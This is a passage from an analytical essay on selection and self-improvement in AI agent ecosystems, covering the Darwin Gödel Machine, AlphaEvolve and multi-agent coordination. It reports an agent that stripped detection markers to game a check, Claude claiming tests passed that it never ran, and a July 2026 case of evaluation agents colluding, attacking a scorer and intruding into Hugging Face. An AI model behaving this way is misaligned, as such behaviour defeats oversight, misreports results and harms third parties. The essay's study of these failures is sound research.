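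Without such a fix, copies diverge mainly where the model gives substantial probability to more than one token. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) compares token probabilities across several processors, models and batch sizes. Probabilities near 0 or 1 hardly varied, while those between 0.2 and 0.8 varied significantly. The differences can affect accuracy as well as wording. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) cites work by Atil and colleagues in which accuracy on the same tests, at temperature zero, varied by double-digit percentages between runs. It also warns that a provider may put a new version behind an old model name, so two customers who think they are using the same component may be using different ones.

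Small differences between copies of an agent accumulate as it works. If two copies have a 99% chance of choosing the same action at each step, they have about a 37% chance of choosing the same action at all of the first 100 steps. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) classifies such differences by where they arise. The table applies this classification to the coding service.

| Where copies diverge | Example | How to keep them together |
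|---|---|---|
| Choice of tokens | The planner happens to pick a different word | Fix the random numbers |
| Server | Heavy traffic changes the order of addition | Use programs that ignore batch size |
| Context | One planner has notes from last week's repair | Supply the same prompt, notes and tool list |
| Control program | A slow reply makes one planner try again | Fix the timing and retry rules |
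| Environment | Someone has edited the customer's code | Run both on a stored snapshot |

Only the first two rows concern the model's own computation. Even if a company got both exactly right, its planners could still behave differently because they work for different customers.

These measurements don't show that copies lack a common goal, though. The answers "Queens" and "New York City" are both correct, and two planners can fix a bug in different ways while sharing a tendency to make too many calls. Collective agency requires only the shared tendency. Identical outputs matter more to an engineer who wants to replay a failure.

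### When copying stops selection

The same fidelity that preserves a useful trait can also bring selection to an end. In the Price equation, selection depends on the covariance between fitness and a trait. For two versions of a tool with shares *p* and 1 − *p*, this covariance is

*p*(1 − *p*) × (difference in fitness) × (difference in trait).

The first factor is 0.25 when the versions are equally common, about 0.01 when one makes up 99% of the population, and zero when it makes up the whole population. If developers in the four-tool registry kept making exact copies and preferring tools with more calls, the average would approach five calls per job as tool D, the worst of the four, spread through the registry. It would go no higher, because exact copying can't produce a tool that makes six calls.

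The encrypted machines discussed earlier deliberately rely on exact copying. *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices* credits the proposal to the Foresight Institute, a nanotechnology organisation. In a close software equivalent, a developer can compute a short fingerprint of an approved file, and other computers can refuse to run any file whose fingerprint differs. Changing a single bit almost certainly changes the fingerprint, so they would reject an altered copy.

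But the fingerprint covers only the files someone thought to check. Yudkowsky expected inherited faults outside the encrypted instructions to have little effect. Notes and prompts are a more serious case, because a language model reads them and acts on them. If agents pass on notes that happen to get those agents used more often, selection can act on the notes while the weights stay frozen.

Identical copies also make faults easier to study. When Intel moved a production process to new factories, engineers noticed a subtle problem in the chips' metal wiring. Because nearly everything else matched, they only had to check the few differences, and within a week they traced the problem to a typing error in a recipe. Someone who finds a fault in one stored model has found it in every copy, whereas an inspector who catches one dishonest clerk learns little about the others.

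Exact copying also makes testing more useful, within limits. If an approved version passes 10,000 independent tests without a failure, its true failure rate is probably below about 3 in 10,000. No company could test each of its employees that thoroughly. But at that rate, copies that handle a million jobs a day could still fail up to 300 times a day, and the estimate holds only if the real jobs resemble the tests. A rare input that triggers a fault in one copy will also tend to trigger it in the others. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers before engineers found the error, though they had to find it only once.

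Whether exact copying helps selection or stops it depends mostly on how many new versions appear. Suppose a registry makes 100,000 copies per cycle and developers edit one in 10,000. Each cycle then produces ten new versions, while the unedited copies preserve everything selection has already favoured. This is close to ideal for building up a complex trait, and much better than if developers rewrote every tool they copied. With no edits, selection stops once the most-copied version has displaced the rest.

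Someone needs the authority to stop the edits, as Intel's executive understood. The coding service could run only approved versions of its planner and clear the planner's notes after each job, but calls might still rise because outside developers keep adding tools to the registry. To prevent that, the company would also have to approve each tool, and every outside improvement would then wait for a reviewer. The company also couldn't impose the rule on anyone running a model whose weights are already public.

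## What changes when new variants are designed rather than random?

Edits to the tools in an AI ecosystem are usually deliberate. A developer who changes a tool usually expects the change to help, and can also give a language model the tool's code and a record of its failures and ask for a better version. This is directed variation, in which a designer or reasoning system makes new variants to try to improve on the old ones. Mutations in DNA, by contrast, arise whether or not they would help the organism.

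### Why blind search needs so many trials

Suppose a better version of a tool differs from the current one in three lines, and a random edit has a 1 in 1,000 chance of getting any particular line right. If each corrected line helps by itself, selection can keep each correction as it appears, and a few thousand trials are enough. If the corrections help only together, a single copy has to get all three lines right at once, which has a 1 in a billion chance.

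The versions between the original and an improved version may be worse than the original, since a program with only half a repair often doesn't run. Biologists call this a fitness valley. Selection tends to remove these variants before any reaches the improved version, although a very large population sometimes crosses the valley by luck.

Blind search also learns little from each failure. In *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning*, Branwen imagines a business owner who makes millions of decisions and learns only whether the business goes bankrupt, which is one bit of information about all of them. Methods that can trace a result back to particular decisions need far less experience. One of them, PILCO, builds a model of its surroundings and plans with it. It can learn to balance a pole on a moving cart in as few as 10 attempts, whereas standard reinforcement learning can struggle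 to do it in 10,000. But PILCO needs too much computation to handle much harder problems.

Language models offer a more general way to use such information because they can read both a program and an account of what went wrong with it. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) describes an early system, Evolution through Large Models, that used language models as "intelligent mutation operators".

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

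*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) presents a coding agent that edits its own program. It is named after Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite will help. Such proofs are impossible in practice, so the Darwin version tests each rewrite instead. The language model inside the agent stays fixed while the edits change the program around it, often called the scaffold, which contains the prompts, tools and working procedures.

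The main run began with an archive of one agent, which could run commands and view or overwrite whole files. Each cycle then went as follows:

1. **Choosing a parent.** The system draws an agent from the archive at random. Its chance is proportional to 1/(1 + *e*^(−10(*a* − 0.5))) × 1/(1 + *n*), where *a* is the share of test tasks it solves and *n* is the number of working children it already has.
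2. **Finding a weakness.** OpenAI's o1 model reads the parent's code and its log from a failed task, picks one general improvement, and writes it up as a request to a programmer.
3. **Editing.** The parent carries out the request on its own code, which produces a child.
4. **Testing.** The child tries 10 programming tasks. If it can do basic editing, it tries 50 more, and the strongest agents face 200 in total. Every child that can still edit code joins the archive, even if it scores worse than its parent.

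By this formula, an agent that solves a fifth of its tasks and has no children is about as likely to become a parent as one that solves half but already has nine working children. Weak designs therefore still have a real chance of producing descendants.

After 80 cycles the best agent solved 50% of the tasks on SWE-bench, a collection of real bug reports from open-source projects, up from 20%. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The SWE-bench run cost about $22,000 and took about two weeks, or roughly four hours per new agent. The improvements also worked with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had played no part in the search. It solved 19% of SWE-bench tasks with the original scaffold and 59.5% with the evolved one.

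Many later agents built on an edit that replaced the command for overwriting a whole file with one for replacing a single passage. The edit changed the tool's menu, described the new command to the model, added the function that carries it out, and included five tests. Most of these changes would have been useless or harmful without the others, so blind search would have had great trouble finding them together.

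Designed edits still fail often. Only 51.3% of the agents in the SWE-bench run could edit code at all. Two agents in the winning lineage also scored below their parents, at cycles 4 and 56, before scores recovered. Discarding every child that scored below its parent would have ended that lineage at cycle 4.

### What has overtaken it

By August 2026, a small open-weight model scored higher before any evolution than the Darwin Gödel Machine had at the end of its run. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) started with that model, Alibaba's Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which solved 68.3% of a 60-task sample of SWE-bench. The system raised this to 78.3% with 24 self-edits, in about four days on eight graphics processors. The Huxley-Gödel Machine, an earlier successor to the Darwin Gödel Machine that favours parents whose descendants have done well overall, reached 73.3% from the same starting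 point.

The Mendel version gives the editor more to compare. Suppose a failure could come from any of ten parts of an agent. If a second failure has the same cause and involves only two of those parts, the editor has two parts to check instead of ten. An agent that failed a task can also read how an agent from another lineage handled it, then write a version of the technique that suits its own code. Bacteria also borrow across lineages, but they take in the DNA itself, which may not work in its new surroundings.

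On a sample of Polyglot tasks, the full system's score rose from 50.8% to 93.2%. It reached only 79.7% when it didn't compare one agent's results across tasks, and 74.6% when it didn't borrow. The Huxley-Gödel Machine, which does neither, reached 77.9%, slightly more than the version without borrowing. Some of these gaps are probably due to luck, since Liu and colleagues could afford few repeat runs.

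Other successors change parts that the Darwin Gödel Machine kept fixed. Its designers wrote the procedure that turns failures into requests, and no agent could alter it. *Hyperagents* (2026) makes that procedure editable as well. *Self Improvement via Fast Tree-search* (2026) describes the Red Queen Gödel Machine, in which a reviewer agent evolves alongside the coding agent it reviews.

AlphaEvolve, Google DeepMind's search system, applies directed variation to programs (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, *AlphaEvolve*, 2025). A user supplies a starting program and a function that scores candidates. Gemini models then write edits based on earlier programs and their scores, and the system stores promising results for later prompts. It found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, the first improvement in that setting in 56 years. On more than 50 open mathematical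 problems, it matched the best known result in about 75% of cases and beat it in about 20%. It also sped up the training of the models it runs on.

AlphaEvolve needs only thousands of samples, while its predecessor, FunSearch, used millions from smaller models. The two systems tackled different problems, but the gap suggests how many trials a better designer can save. *CodeEvolve* (2025) presents an open-source system that matched or beat AlphaEvolve's reported results on five of nine benchmarks. Google made AlphaEvolve available to all its cloud customers in July 2026 (Beyer, 2026, *We're rolling out AlphaEvolve widely to solve Google Cloud customers' hardest problems*).

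### Does the proposer or the selection do the work?

Zhang and colleagues tested their system with parts removed or simplified. The Polyglot figures come from a 50-task sample, so the full system's score differs from the one above.

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot sample |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Always edits the best agent so far | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| The original agent makes every edit | 39.0% | 28.0% |
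| No archive, always edits the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

Removing the archive hurt performance most, because a bad edit then held back every later agent. Always editing the best agent also gave a lower score than the looser selection rule. The archive seems to help mainly by keeping mediocre designs available, some of which lead to better ones. The system can therefore cross a fitness valley through these designs as well as by making one large jump.

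For mathematical problems, selection between rounds may matter much less. Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026), in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, compared ShinkaEvolve, an open-source system similar to AlphaEvolve, with two simpler methods on nine problems, giving each method $20 per problem. The first sampled many independent programs from a model and kept the best, which matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four problems. The second showed the model a few randomly chosen earlier programs that had run successfully, whatever their scores, and matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on six. Both simpler methods selected by score only once, at the end. ShinkaEvolve had only one run per problem, so a few of these results could change with repetition.

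How people set up the problem made a larger difference than which method they used. On one problem, where a smaller number is better, every method improved the known bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521. After Gideoni and colleagues rewrote the problem to cover a wider class of functions, every method reached 0.3482.

Pelleriti and colleagues also found that much of a breakthrough comes from the model and its prompt. They took 36 prompts that had each led to a new record during a search and ran each one ten more times. The model almost never wrote the same program again, but the median rerun got 76% of the original score. Selection still contributed, because the prompts contained programs kept from earlier rounds.

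The models didn't use their freedom very well. Their most common edit was to adjust numbers in the program, which takes no great insight. When the researchers took a program from the middle of a run and gave an ordinary tuning method 24 tries at adjusting its numbers, the result matched or beat the run's final result in 13 of 15 cases. Changes to a program's overall structure were more likely to help than other edits, but the models made them less often.

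Most of the improvement therefore seems to come from the proposer when a good answer is close to what the model can already write. Memory of earlier variants matters more when improvements have to build on one another, as they do when an agent keeps rewriting itself. A stronger model helps in both cases. AlphaEvolve did better as its underlying models improved. The starting scores of the Darwin and Mendel machines differed by 48 points, more than either machine gained by evolving on SWE-bench, though their starting scaffolds may differ too.

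### Larger steps in fewer cycles

A round of selection supplies only a few bits of information, as with the bankruptcies discussed earlier. The edit that added the new file command was dozens of lines long, and nearly all the information in it came from the language model. In the Price equation, the direct effect of such an edit belongs to the transmission term. A few dozen designed edits may therefore do what blind mutation could not do in thousands of generations, so the number of generations is a poor guide to how far a system like this can change.

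This weakens the safeguard of freezing changes after a set number of cycles, which limits how far a harmful variant can spread but not how different the next variant may be. If the coding service caps calls at three per job, a language model that reads about the cap could, on its first attempt, write a tool that splits each job in two. The company's engineers could use the same ability to write a repair, but they would first have to notice the new tool.

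### Can a reviewer rely on the stated reason?

A designed change can come with an explanation, which a mutation never has. AlphaEvolve's models can describe the idea behind an edit before writing it, and every edit in the Darwin Gödel Machine begins as a written request. A reviewer can test such an explanation. If a developer says that a tool's extra call is meant to catch errors, the coding service can count how often the call catches one.

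Zhang and colleagues report a case in which the explanation would have misled a hurried reader. Claude sometimes wrote that it had run tests and they had all passed, when it had run none. The researchers used the Darwin Gödel Machine to look for a fix. Their program put markers in the log whenever the agent really used a tool, and treated any markers in the model's own text as a sign of an invented result. One agent got a perfect score after only two edits in its lineage. It had stopped writing the markers, despite an instruction not to change them, so the check found nothing even though Claude could still invent results.

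A comment in the edited code reads "Use structured format instead of text markers". This accurately describes the edit but doesn't mention that it defeated the check. The code doesn't show whether the model intended that result. The researchers found the problem by inspecting the change rather than from the comment or the score.

One case can't show how often this happens, but a 2025 Anthropic study of the reasoning that models write before they answer provides related evidence. The researchers slipped hints into test questions, and when Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, it mentioned the hint only about a quarter of the time. Explaining an answer differs from explaining an edit, but the result is a good reason to test whether a stated purpose is accurate.

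Reviewers can also examine the edit itself. Pelleriti and colleagues had a language model sort edits into nine types, such as bug fixes and changes for speed. On a sample of 200 edits, its labels exactly matched a human reader's 74.5% of the time. But an edit's type may not reveal its effect. For example, a reader could have labelled the removal of the markers as routine tidying.

### A fast loop inside a slow one

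A designer works toward a model of success, such as a benchmark score or a belief about what customers want, and that model can be wrong. *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning* argues that slow selection by real outcomes therefore remains necessary. Branwen describes a fast inner loop that learns from a convenient but possibly misleading measure, nested inside a slow, wasteful outer loop that selects by results such as death, bankruptcy or defeat. The outer loop eventually removes inner loops that have learned the wrong thing.

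DeepMind used this arrangement to train a population of 30 agents to play capture the flag in the video game Quake. Within a match, each agent learned from points for events such as taking a flag. An agent can collect many points and still lose, so a second process compared agents by matches won. It replaced the weaker agents with altered copies of the stronger ones and changed how many points they received for each kind of event. Learning from wins alone would have been extremely slow, because the result of each match gives at most about one bit of information about thousands of actions.

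Predicting success from a design is hard even in a narrow setting. In *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget*, Darzi, Balija and He (2026) scored proposed edits to a coding agent before running them. The predicted and measured rankings had correlations of only 0.18 to 0.34, where 1 is perfect agreement. If scores follow a bell curve, using such a predictor to choose the best of eight proposals captures roughly a fifth to a third of the gain from perfect foresight. The predictor was a simple formula, and a reasoning model might do better. Still, a weak predictor can be worth using if real tests follow. The method produced slightly better agents than its rivals on average, although its lead over the Huxley-Gödel Machine was small enough to be chance.

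The outer loop also has weaknesses. Bankruptcy tests whether a firm can pay its bills, not whether it does any good. If the coding service charges by the call, surplus calls could help it survive. If one language model designs every tool and makes the same mistake in all of them, choosing among the tools can't remove the mistake. And an outer loop that works through failure can reveal a disastrous flaw only after the disaster has happened.

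Slow feedback also reflects the combined effect of many fast changes. If the service edits its tools every hour and customers renew monthly, the company can't tell which edit lost it a customer. It could learn more by keeping several versions of the registry, assigning customers to them at random, and comparing renewals. It would need to keep the versions separate for at least a month, even though copying the best tools between them would raise the internal score faster.

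An inner loop that designs its variants can aim them directly at the outer test if it can read that test, so the test has to include something the designer can't see or can't fake. Zhang and colleagues hid the code of their marker check from the agents, and found that agents gamed the score more often when they could see the code. Hiding the code would make no difference if the variants were random mutations.

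In scientific work, the outer loop often consists of people who revise the goal. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes specialists who used AlphaEvolve on mathematical problems. They spent many months discovering constraints they had left out and finding scores that led the system to valid solutions. A single search may take hours, but the specialists often realized what they should have asked for only after seeing its results.

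## Do reasoning components organise themselves into a larger agent?

A language model that can design tools can also reason about the system it works in. The coding service's planner can predict what other planners will do and send them messages. If several planners agreed on a plan, the service could start pursuing a goal within hours, without rounds of selection.

Officials, unlike genes, can plan together, but they mostly see only part of what their agency does. In *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) give the example of a Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts without understanding what the accounting system did for the economy. They point out that AI agents can copy themselves, give the copies parts of a problem and then combine the results.

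The closest human precedent is probably people who organise inside an institution, such as workers who form a union or officers who plan a coup. They understand the institution and can plan together, but they may need months to find each other and build trust, and they risk their jobs or their lives. Törnberg (2026), in *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI*, notes that human institutions often rely on lasting identities, reputations and returned favours. Operators can copy, replace or reconfigure an AI agent, so theories about human groups are only a starting point.

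### Three routes to a larger agent

Selection among arrangements needs the least intelligence of the routes to a larger agent. People or programs keep some combinations of components and drop others, until the surviving combinations act as if they had a goal. The coding service might keep pairing its planner with whichever tools generate the most calls, although neither the planner nor the tools aim to generate more calls.

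In deliberate coordination, the components work out a shared plan. For example, planners that learn of a three-call cap might agree to lend each other unused calls. In enlistment, one component already acts as an agent and gets the others to help it. A planner trying to finish a hard repair might write instructions into notes that other planners read and follow.

Each route needs a different remedy. Engineers could tell the routes apart by looking at how the behaviour starts and then changing one thing at a time.

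| Evidence | Selection among arrangements | Deliberate coordination | Enlistment |
|---|---|---|---|
| How the behaviour starts | Gradually, over many selection cycles | Quickly, once components find each other | Quickly, from one component's plan |
| Messages and written reasoning | Need not mention the goal | Many components discuss it | One component has it first and passes it on |
| Engineers freeze copying and ranking | It stops growing | It continues | It continues |
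| Engineers block messages | It continues | It breaks down | It breaks down |
| Engineers remove the most active component | Little changes | Little changes | The others return to their own tasks |

These tests can mislead. Components that run on the same model may coordinate without messages, because each can guess what the others will do. If engineers remove the leader, another component may take its place. The routes can also combine, for example when training rewards models for working together and the models later organise themselves.

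### The July 2026 intrusion

In July 2026 OpenAI used an evaluation called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could exploit software flaws. It launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone in an isolated environment. About 1,200 of them began to communicate, and about 700 of those then took part in an intrusion into Hugging Face, the model repository. OpenAI calls this the first known case of a group of AI agents attacking without authorisation.

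OpenAI let three outside researchers examine the agents' messages and about 1,300 transcripts. Two came from METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) estimate that about 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had trained the research model to be persistent and to work with other agents.

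| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| May | Agents in training start leaving each other notes in a shared service that supplies software packages |
| 6 July | OpenAI switches to a fresh copy of the service, which erases the notes |
| 8 July | An agent stuck on its task starts a new message board there |
| 9 July | Another agent begins assigning work to the rest |
| 11 July | Hundreds of agents join the intrusion |
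| 12 July | Many agents, including the attack's main coordinators, stop running at the same time |
| 13 July | Hugging Face locks out the remaining agents |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion without knowing whose agents were responsible |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds evidence that its own agents were involved, and tells the public a day later |

The board began with a request for help from an agent that had concluded its task was impossible. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By 13 July the agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files. Most of the agents seem to have come to the board because they were stuck. OpenAI reports that no model has ever solved 198 (22%) of the evaluation's 898 tasks. Those tasks make up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board.

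On the second day, an agent with the same task as the founder, but a much larger budget, took over the founder's notes. It decided to delegate and sent hundreds of assignments. Agents that accepted them often passed on parts of the work. Of 30 agents that Wijk and colleagues picked at random, nine had received work that originated with this coordinator. The agents also developed rules for sharing equipment that let an agent own a file, ask others to hold off, or veto a plan.

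Most of this work was meant to make an automated scorer accept answers the agents had obtained by cheating. The agents believed the scorer would read their transcripts and reject such answers. They spent days trying to defeat this check, but as far as Wijk and colleagues could tell, OpenAI didn't use one.

Some agents gave up their own chance of success to help the others. An agent near the end of its budget might run an experiment that could crash its environment, so the others could learn from the result. Other agents recruited these volunteers and sometimes pressured them. The sacrifice was often smaller than it sounds, because many volunteers believed they had already spoiled their own attempts.

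The agents attacked Hugging Face mainly because they hoped to find information about the scorer there. Over 90% of the 533 agents active on the board during the attack joined in. Some took on particular parts of the work while others coordinated. The agents ran code on 41 of the company's data-processing workers and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) counted more than 17,000 recorded events and attributed the group's attack to a single autonomous agent system acting through many short-lived environments.

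### Which route did the agents take?

Deliberate coordination fits the July events best. The founder asked for ideas, and agents that found the board chose to join. A language model labelled the motives of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour, and could give each agent more than one motive. It labelled 97 as wanting access to the scorer or information about it, 25 as following an assignment or a division of labour, and 21 as wanting to help their peers or the group. Wijk and colleagues had no time to check these labels closely.

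Enlistment contributed, but it can't explain most of the joining. Even while the coordinator was active, it sent only about 10% of the assignments on the board, and other agents led the attack. Activity fell sharply after the sudden stop on 12 July, but the cause could have been either the loss of leaders or the loss of the many other agents that stopped at the same moment.

Selection during training had already inclined the models to look for other agents to work with before the evaluation began. OpenAI found that agents had sometimes left notes in shared systems and that training then reinforced this habit. Over one training run, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly flat, but the rate of more serious cases, such as passing data to other agents, rose sharply.

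Many agents knew that the attack was outside their task. One gave its reason for going ahead as "task impossible, peers doing it". A search of the transcripts found three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that tried.

The agents were less organised than their talk of owners and vetoes suggests. The coordinator complained of duplicate work, and two agents separately invented personal mailboxes. One agent gave the others about 40 seconds to veto a risky plan, then went ahead when none replied. The founder apparently never realised that it had inspired the other agents to start posting, so it too only partly understood the group. Wijk and colleagues relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of the material, and warn that the model may have made the agents look better coordinated than they were.

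### Teams that do worse than one agent

Controlled experiments show that groups of capable agents can easily fail. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of one manager and eight coders, all running on the same Claude model. Each team had to write a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treatment cost $4,000, discharge cost $500, and a missed case was fatal.

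The agents had instructions to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000. No program could do both, so the experiment measured which goal the agents would give up. The test group had 100 patients, 28 of them with sepsis. To reach 95%, a program had to treat at least 27 of those 28, which brings the average cost to $1,445 even if it treats no one else.

With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for programs written by teams than for those written by a single agent. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but about 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, while the others had gaps of 12 to 17. Evidently, making the members more capable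 does not make the team's behaviour predictable.

The main cause in the sepsis task seems to be diffusion of responsibility, which psychologists have studied in bystanders who each leave an emergency to someone else. Teams tested the finished program less often than single agents did, noticed harm less often, and were less likely to try to fix it when they noticed. Across the five models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams. Once the researchers accounted for those three behaviours, the difference fell to about 4 points. The evidence was weaker for the news task, where the behaviours consistently explained part of the gap only for Opus 4.7. The findings are also limited because a language model did the labelling and all the teams ran on Claude models.

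A team that misses patients with sepsis probably doesn't value money more than lives, even though it looks that way, because it can miss cases simply when nobody has the job of checking. Showing that the team was pursuing savings would require changing the costs and seeing whether it adjusted its choices, which Srinivasan and colleagues did not try. They found that appointing a safety lead and writing a safety specification usually closed most of the gap.

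Conflicting demands create further problems. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared teams in which each user had a separate agent with a single coordinator that served everybody. Agents in these teams could message each other. The 77 scenarios covered four settings where users had to share something scarce. The table gives results for three of the settings, each as a percentage of the best possible outcome.

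| Setting | Opus 5, coordinator | Opus 5, team | Sonnet 5, coordinator | Sonnet 5, team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers sharing a computing budget | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
| Programmers waiting to merge code before a deadline | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |
| Urgent patients at a full clinic, with facts spread over several calls | 85% | 70% | 60% | 45% |

In the fourth setting, personal assistants arranged group meals and trips. The coordinator honoured one user's special request about twice as often as the teams did. Someone had nearly always sent the request to the agent that placed the order, but in a third to a half of cases that agent ordered before the message arrived. In about two-thirds to three-quarters of runs, at least one agent edited the shared order in a way that worked against the request.

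As teams sharing a computing budget grew from four agents to sixteen, the proportion of Sonnet 5 agents that did anything at all fell from 66% to 10%. Messaging didn't always help. At the clinic, Opus 5 teams had an 81% success rate when their agents could read shared patient notes but not message each other, and 69.5% when they could also send messages.

In the budget setting, GPT and Qwen agents dealt with the conflict by cancelling or shrinking other users' jobs without consent, about four to seven times per run, while Opus 5 agents never did this. Runs with this interference usually scored higher than other runs of the same scenario. An agent that imposes its own plan may therefore help a group that can't agree on one, which is a reason to take enlistment seriously.

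These failures are not inevitable. With clearer instructions, the Opus 5 clinic teams reached 95% across all scenarios, well above the coordinator's 84%.

The agents in the July incident had an easier problem in one respect, because a discovery posted on a board helps every reader, whereas a computing budget or an appointment used by one person is unavailable to others. If each of 700 agents has a 1% chance of finding something useful, and their attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99⁷⁰⁰, or about 99.9%. The real chance would be lower because copies of one model tend to fail in the same ways. Even so, such a group can waste most of its effort and still get results, which a clinic can't do because each patient needs a separate appointment.

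### Measuring more than the sum of the parts

A group can succeed without coordinating, through one good member or a lucky guess. Riedl (2025), in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, tests for coordination with a guessing game. Each agent names a whole number, and the numbers must add up to a hidden target. The agents can't communicate, don't know how many others are playing, and learn only whether the total was too high or too low.

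Identical agents do badly at this game. If ten agents always name the same number as each other, their total is a multiple of ten, so they can never reach a target of 304. They also overshoot, because when each adds 10, the total rises by 100. To succeed, some agents have to change their numbers while others keep theirs. In 7,150 trial games with GPT-4.1, each extra member lowered the odds of success by about 8%. At that rate, the odds for a group of fifteen are little more than a third of those for a group of three.

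*Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) reports a similar difficulty in groups of nine agents that had to divide their requests between resources. For one model, Sol, putting a different number in each agent's prompt raised the average number of completed jobs from 6.00 to 7.25. Giving all nine agents the same number lowered it to 5.12. Exact copies may need an arbitrary difference to share out work.

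To measure coordination, Riedl asks whether the group as a whole predicts its own next state better than its members do separately. Let *Vₜ* be the group's error in round *t* and *Xₖ,ₜ* the guess of agent *k*, measured from an equal share of the target. *I*(*A*; *B*) is the information, in bits, that *A* gives about *B*. The score is

*S* = *I*(*Vₜ*; *Vₜ₊₁*) − Σₖ *I*(*Xₖ,ₜ*; *Vₜ₊₁*).

Suppose two agents each toss a coin, and the next result depends only on whether the coins match. Knowing whether they match gives one bit of information about that result, while either coin alone gives none, so the score is 1. A positive score means that the whole carries information that no single part carries.

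Riedl tested groups of ten agents under three sets of instructions and found signs of such joint information in all three. Groups given plain instructions showed little alignment towards the target. Giving the agents different personas led them to settle into different roles. When the prompt also told them to think about what the others might do, their contributions began to complement each other. *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (Riedl and Rosas, 2026) reports that joint information and alignment predicted success together, but not separately.

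A positive score is weak evidence of a shared goal, because the plain groups had joint information without much direction. The score can also miss a group that acts as one. If ten exact copies each carry the same bit about the next round, the score is 1 − 10 = −9, even though the group is very easy to predict as a single agent. Riedl and Rosas accept that cloned components provide only redundant information, so they don't count the clones' behaviour as emergent. The behavioural test is more useful for someone worried about a million copies with the same bad habit.

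### Did the goal outlast the task?

Törnberg argues that coordination in the July incident produced shared objectives beyond the agents' assigned tasks. That is true of the attack, which no task called for. But nearly every agent was already trying to get a passing score on its own task, and the group's main project was a way to get one. The collective goal was therefore mostly an individual goal that many agents shared. The best evidence that it went beyond this is that some agents risked their own runs for the others.

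Some of the group's work outlasted its members. The founder handed its notes to a successor, and later agents found the board and adopted its conventions. On 19 July, agents running on a different internal model used material left from the earlier activity to regain access to OpenAI's systems. This shows that what one group leaves behind can make the next more capable, but the later agents had their own evaluation to pass, so they need not have inherited any aim from the earlier group.

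A new board appeared two days after OpenAI erased the old one, which looks more like a single agent persisting. But OpenAI had trained the research model while agents were using the earlier boards, so each new agent could have brought the habit from training, even if no group survived in between.

The agents' interest in Hugging Face also depended on its usefulness. The agent that had coordinated the earlier work lost interest when its helpers found no link between the company's systems and the evaluation. Evans and colleagues expect AI collectives to form when a problem requires them and dissolve once it is solved. The July group mostly fits that description, although its runs ended before it had solved anything. The experiments can't settle whether such groups dissolve once a problem is solved, because each experiment stops when its task does.

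A better test would give new agents an old message board and tasks they can solve honestly. If they still carried on with the earlier group's project, that group's goal would have outlasted the task. Unsolved tasks were concentrated on the July board, which suggests that most agents with solvable tasks would simply have done their work.

In commercial use, though, the task may never end. The coding service's planners would run into the cap on calls every day. If they all tend to look for partners and can read each other's notes, they could keep rebuilding a scheme to get around the cap, even if the company clears every planner's memory after each job.

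## Can the records show what happened and why?

If the coding service's planners kept rebuilding a scheme to get around the cap, its engineers would want to know when the scheme began, which change triggered it, and whether undoing that change would end it. A computer can store every input, output, tool call and version as it occurs, so the engineers could have far better evidence than a palaeontologist or a market regulator, but only if someone decided to keep the records they need.

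### What each process leaves behind

| Process | Main records | What is usually missing |
|---|---|---|
| Evolution | Fossils, genomes of living species | Most soft tissue and behaviour, and nearly all the lineages that died out |
| Markets | Prices, trades, company accounts | Why people bought or sold, and most of what happens inside a firm |
| Bureaucracies | Files, minutes, budgets | Informal conversations, and reasons that officials preferred not to write down |
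| AI ecosystems | Potentially every input, output, tool call and version | Reasons, events on other companies' systems, and anything nobody set up a log for |

Even a very full record of events may not explain them. Regulators had detailed trading data from the Flash Crash and still took nearly five months to publish a full account.

AI developers often keep far fewer records than they could. Laufer and colleagues found that only 67% of the 1.86 million models on Hugging Face had a model card, and that the cards were getting shorter. Precise-looking data can also be wrong. Hugging Face gives 2 March 2022 as the creation date of every model uploaded before that day, because it had not tracked dates until then.

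### Logs that are hard to rewrite

An append-only log accepts new entries at the end but doesn't let anyone change or delete old ones. Engineers can make tampering visible with a cryptographic hash, the kind of fingerprint that lets a computer recognise an approved file. A hash is a short string of characters computed from some data, and its designers intend that nobody can feasibly find different data with the same hash. Each entry's hash can also cover the one before it:

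*hₙ* = *H*(*hₙ₋₁*, *eₙ*),

where *eₙ* is the new entry and *H* the hash function. Changing entry 50 changes its hash and therefore every later hash.

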